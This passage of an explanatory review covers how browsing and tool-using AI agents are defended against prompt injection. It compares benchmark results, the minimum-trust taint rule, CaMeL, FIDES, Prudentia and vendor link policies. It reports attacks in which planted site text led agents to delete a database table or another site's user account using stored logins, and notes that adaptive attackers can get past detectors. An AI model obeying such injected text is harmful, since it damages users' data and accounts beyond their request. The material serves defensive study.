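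*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested whole agents on WASP, a benchmark with simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit. The agent had to comment on a post or upvote it while the site also contained text written to divert it. Agents without special protection were diverted in 15% to 29% of cases on GitLab and 36% to 61% on Reddit, depending on the model. Most of the testing takes place within one site, although some attacks require the agent to follow a link.

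*MUZZLE* (2026) includes attacks that cross from one application to another. In one scenario, text on a classified-ads site led the agent to delete a table from a business database in two of five runs. In another, text on a code-hosting site led it to delete the user's account on an unrelated forum in one of five runs. The agent logged in to the second application with stored credentials, although the user's task did not involve that application. The agents had no dedicated defences and ran on models such as GPT-4o, so newer, protected agents may do better. But a similar attack on any agent with stored logins could cause damage on sites the user never asked it to visit.

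Attacks seem more likely to succeed on longer tasks. *WebTrap* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks on one set of tasks succeeded 50% of the time when the task took 6 steps, 58% when it took 8 and 67% when it took 10. Attackers who adapt to a detector or to a model's safety training can usually get past it, according to research that Kolluri and colleagues cite.

### The least trusted source

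A method from computer security can protect the agent without estimating how likely each page is to be bad. Software records which sources could have influenced an action and blocks the action if any of them isn't trusted enough. Under the minimum rule, a result is trusted only as much as the least trusted source that influenced it, however many links away that source is.

Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, defines the rule for agents that call tools, such as a web fetcher or an email program. Every piece of data has one of five trust levels, from lowest to highest:

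1. descriptions of tools, which an outside server may supply
2. output from untrusted tools, such as raw web pages
3. output from trusted tools
4. the user's messages
5. the operator's instructions

The software keeps a graph of tool calls and the data that went into and came out of them. For any item v in the graph,

MinTrust(v) = the lowest trust level among all the data that v depends on, directly or indirectly

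By default, the software blocks any call whose MinTrust is below level 3. Chinaei also states a property called monotonic taint, under which trust can never rise from one step to the next. If v depends on u, then MinTrust(v) ≤ MinTrust(u).

On the journey, a developer could assign the documentation at A to level 3. B is on level 2 because strangers can post there. Once the agent has read B and followed its link, nothing that results can rank above level 2, whatever C and E contain. The software would therefore block E's installer, and would also block it if A linked straight to E or if E were 20 links away. An agent could follow five links through level 3 pages and lose no trust, whereas dampening by 0.85 per link would reduce its trust to 0.44.

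Summarising a page doesn't make it more trustworthy either. If the agent passes E's steps through a trusted formatting tool, checking only that last tool would reveal nothing wrong, but the graph still leads back to E. The rule also covers pages that aren't on the path. If the agent reads a spam page, returns to A and then runs a command while the spam is still in its context, the command gets the spam page's trust level.

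One drawback of this strictness is that independent confirmation can't raise a level, though it can raise a probability. If ten separate experts recommended E on their own blogs, E would stay on level 2. Developers also shouldn't apply the rule to probabilities. If an answer depends on ten pages that are each sound with probability 0.95, the minimum is 0.95, but the chance that all ten are sound is only 0.60 if they are independent. The levels describe who could have written the data, which is easier to establish than whether the data is true.

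Levels can apply to parts of a result. In one of Chinaei's examples, a contact's name is trusted but the email address beside it is not. At B, software could trust the forum's own record of who wrote each post while distrusting what the posts contain. In Chinaei's test, the software blocked all three attacks, while a simpler check missed them all. But each attack was designed so that blocking it required one of the software's features, so the test can't show how much the software would help in ordinary use.

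### How CaMeL and FIDES enforce labels

Programmers call such records information-flow labels. An integrity label records whether data is trusted, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. If Ann, Ben and Carl may read one document, and Ben, Carl and Dina may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe the process:

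1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but none of the fetched text. It writes a short Python program for the whole task.
2. A separate program, the interpreter, runs the plan and calls the tools.
3. When a step requires understanding untrusted text, a second model reads it. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels of the values involved against a security policy.

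*CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that each label records a value's sources and permitted readers. Fetched text can change a value or determine which branches of the plan the interpreter takes, but it can't add a step.

That works better for a task such as sending a colleague a summary of a document than for browsing. The planning model would have to write its program before the agent found B. It could write a loop that has the second model pick the best link, fetches it and repeats. But it would also have to decide in advance whether to run a file from whatever page the loop ended on.

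Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others. Running CaMeL on every agent lowered the task success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. In a separate test, it cut the attackers' success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%.

The remaining attacks succeeded because one agent included untrusted text in its instructions to another, which treated the text as trusted. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data separately and keeping the labels attached to the data. After this change, no attack succeeded, and the average success rate on the delegated tasks fell by only another 3.2 points.

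A trust score is harder to pass on than a label. Bhatia and Neuman argue that if one company's agent sends a score to another company's agent, the recipient can't check it without the evidence behind it, and sending that evidence could expose private conversations. If an agent received a score of 0.95 for E from a stranger's agent without that evidence, the score would be one more unverified claim.

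Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the planning model work step by step. When a tool returns data less trusted than what the model has already read, FIDES stores the data and shows the model only a name for it, such as "page 1". The model can pass "page 1" to another tool without reading the text, or ask an isolated model a question about it. It can also open the text, but everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted, and FIDES blocks consequential actions such as payments.

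The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o agents completed when nobody was attacking them.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent, no checks | 75 | 70 | 99 | 93 |
| Plain agent, with label checks | 37 | 73 | 38 | 20 |
| FIDES, with label checks | 59 | 41 | 53 | 48 |

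With the checks on, none of the attacks in the benchmark caused a forbidden action, whereas 152 succeeded against the unprotected agent. But FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent, which is a large loss for anyone who is seldom attacked. Stronger models reduced this loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

### When everything becomes untrusted

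The main objection to labels is that almost everything an agent reads soon becomes untrusted. In the AgentDojo tests, adding label checks to the plain agent cut its completion rate on banking tasks from 99% to 38%. Once the agent had read any untrusted data, such as the subject line of a past transaction, the software blocked consequential actions such as payments. The problem is worse for a browsing agent, because nearly every page it opens comes from a stranger, and it isn't much use if reading one forum thread blocks every consequential action.

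Designers can let through small pieces of information from a distant page instead of its whole text. In FIDES, an isolated model can answer a question about a page in a fixed form, such as yes or no, or a choice from a list. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit and a choice from eight options carries three, which leaves no room for an instruction. Costa and colleagues give the example of checking whether an email contains a meeting request. The planning model receives only "yes" and can then arrange the meeting without reading the email.

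But a short answer can still be wrong. If the agent asks about E, "Is this the official installer?", an attacker needs only a "yes". A short answer is safe to act on only if a false one would do little harm, or if it comes from a reliable check. Comparing the installer's checksum with one published at A is reliable because an ordinary program does it and returns only "match" or "no match".

The isolated model can also handle longer text if the planning model never sees the result. It could summarise E, and the software could show the summary to the user without adding it to the planning model's context. This protects the agent's actions, but the user could still be misled. Costa and colleagues note that text in an email could make the isolated model produce an empty summary. A site's instructions about how to describe the site could slant a summary in the same way.

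A separate reader helps most when the agent can choose its next step without knowing what the text says. In AgentDojo, the agent could plan 95% of the office tasks without reading any untrusted text, but only 56% of the banking tasks. The WASP tasks were ideal, because an agent can upvote a post without knowing what it contains. Kolluri and colleagues' newer design, Prudentia, hid all user-written text on the WASP sites. No attack diverted it, and it never needed a person's approval. Following links is much harder this way, because the agent has to read C, or at least a description of it, to know whether to click on D.

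When the agent needs to act on untrusted text, it can ask the user. Prudentia can ask for approval of a single action or for endorsement of the text, which makes the text trusted from then on. If an email contains ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. Prudentia also tells the planning model which actions the labels will block, so the model can plan around them. The table shows how many AgentDojo tasks each agent completed without any approval when running on OpenAI's o3-mini.

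| Agent | Completed with no approval |
|---|---|
| Plain agent that needs approval for every consequential action | 24% |
| Plain agent with label checks | 36% |
| FIDES | 50% |
| Prudentia | 59% |

This comparison makes labels look much better than the earlier one did, because the unprotected agent now has to ask for approval before it acts. The comparison is fair for agents that already ask, as many coding tools do. But no real users took part, so the researchers assumed that people would approve actions in tasks the agent completed and would stop any attack.

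Real people may not be so careful, especially if the requests come often, as both Kolluri and colleagues and Bhatia and Neuman warn. A careless endorsement can do more harm than a careless approval, because a user who endorses a page with a hidden instruction makes the software treat that instruction as trusted. At E, the user may also know less than the agent does. A request that showed the week-old domain and the route through an open forum would give the user more information than a button marked "Allow".

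### Limits that agent builders have published

Companies that build browsing agents have mostly chosen simpler rules about which sites and addresses an agent can use. In December 2025, Google announced limits for agents in its Chrome browser. According to Google's *Chrome Security*, the agent can interact only with origins relevant to the task. CyberInsider's *Google launches new security architecture for AI agents in Chrome* adds that each task has one list of sites the agent can read and another of sites where it can also make changes. On the journey, the agent could be allowed to read B and C but make changes only in the user's own accounts.

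These lists would have made MUZZLE's cross-application attacks much harder, since neither the database nor the forum was related to the user's task. How well a list protects the agent depends on how sites get onto it. If a link at C were enough to add E, an attacker could add sites by publishing links.

A second model, which Google calls the User Alignment Critic, checks each proposed action against the user's goal and can veto it. In describing the newer "auto browse" feature, Google Cloud says the critic was partly inspired by CaMeL and sees only a description of the action, so text on a web page can't reach it directly. The critic should catch an agent that starts emailing the user's contacts during a search for software, but it might well approve E's installer, because the user asked the agent to install the program.

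OpenAI's rule concerns the request for a page, because an address that contains private data discloses it to the server before the agent reads the reply. OpenAI notes that loading an image can have the same effect as opening a page. Every fetch sends data out, so the software should check the labels to see who may read the information in the address.

As the first section explained, OpenAI's agents automatically open only addresses that an independent crawler has already found on the public web. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* calls this mechanism Safe Url. If a request would send out something the agent learned in the conversation, the software either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. Safe Url also covers searches and page visits in Deep Research, and page visits and bookmarks in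 the Atlas browser. The warning describes the link as "not verified", but users can still open it, according to *AI agent link safety*, a summary by the consultancy Gend.

Anthropic's fetch tool accepts any address that has already appeared in the conversation, including links on pages it has fetched. A stricter version would accept only addresses from the user or a search. That would keep attackers from leading the agent from page to page, though they could still reach it through search results. It would also stop the agent from following a link that A's maintainers had chosen carefully.

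The table compares these rules on the journey.

| Rule | What it limits | Effect at E |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome's lists of sites | Where the agent can read or make changes | The agent stays away unless Chrome counts E as relevant |
| OpenAI's public-address check | Which addresses the agent opens automatically | A page on a week-old domain may not be in the index yet, so the agent looks elsewhere or warns the user |
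| Anthropic's known addresses | Which addresses the agent can request | None, because the blog at C supplies the link to D |
| Addresses from the user or a search only | Which addresses the agent can request | The agent can't follow A's link to B, but it can open E if a search returns it |
| Minimum rule | What the agent can do after reading | The agent can read E but can't run its installer |

The first four rules mainly control which pages the agent opens, and an attacker can satisfy some of them by waiting. E passes OpenAI's check once a crawler has indexed it, but that check was designed to protect private data, not to assess whether installers are safe. The minimum rule doesn't depend on E's age or whether E is indexed. It blocks the installer until the user, or a check that doesn't rely on E's own text, provides a reason to run it.
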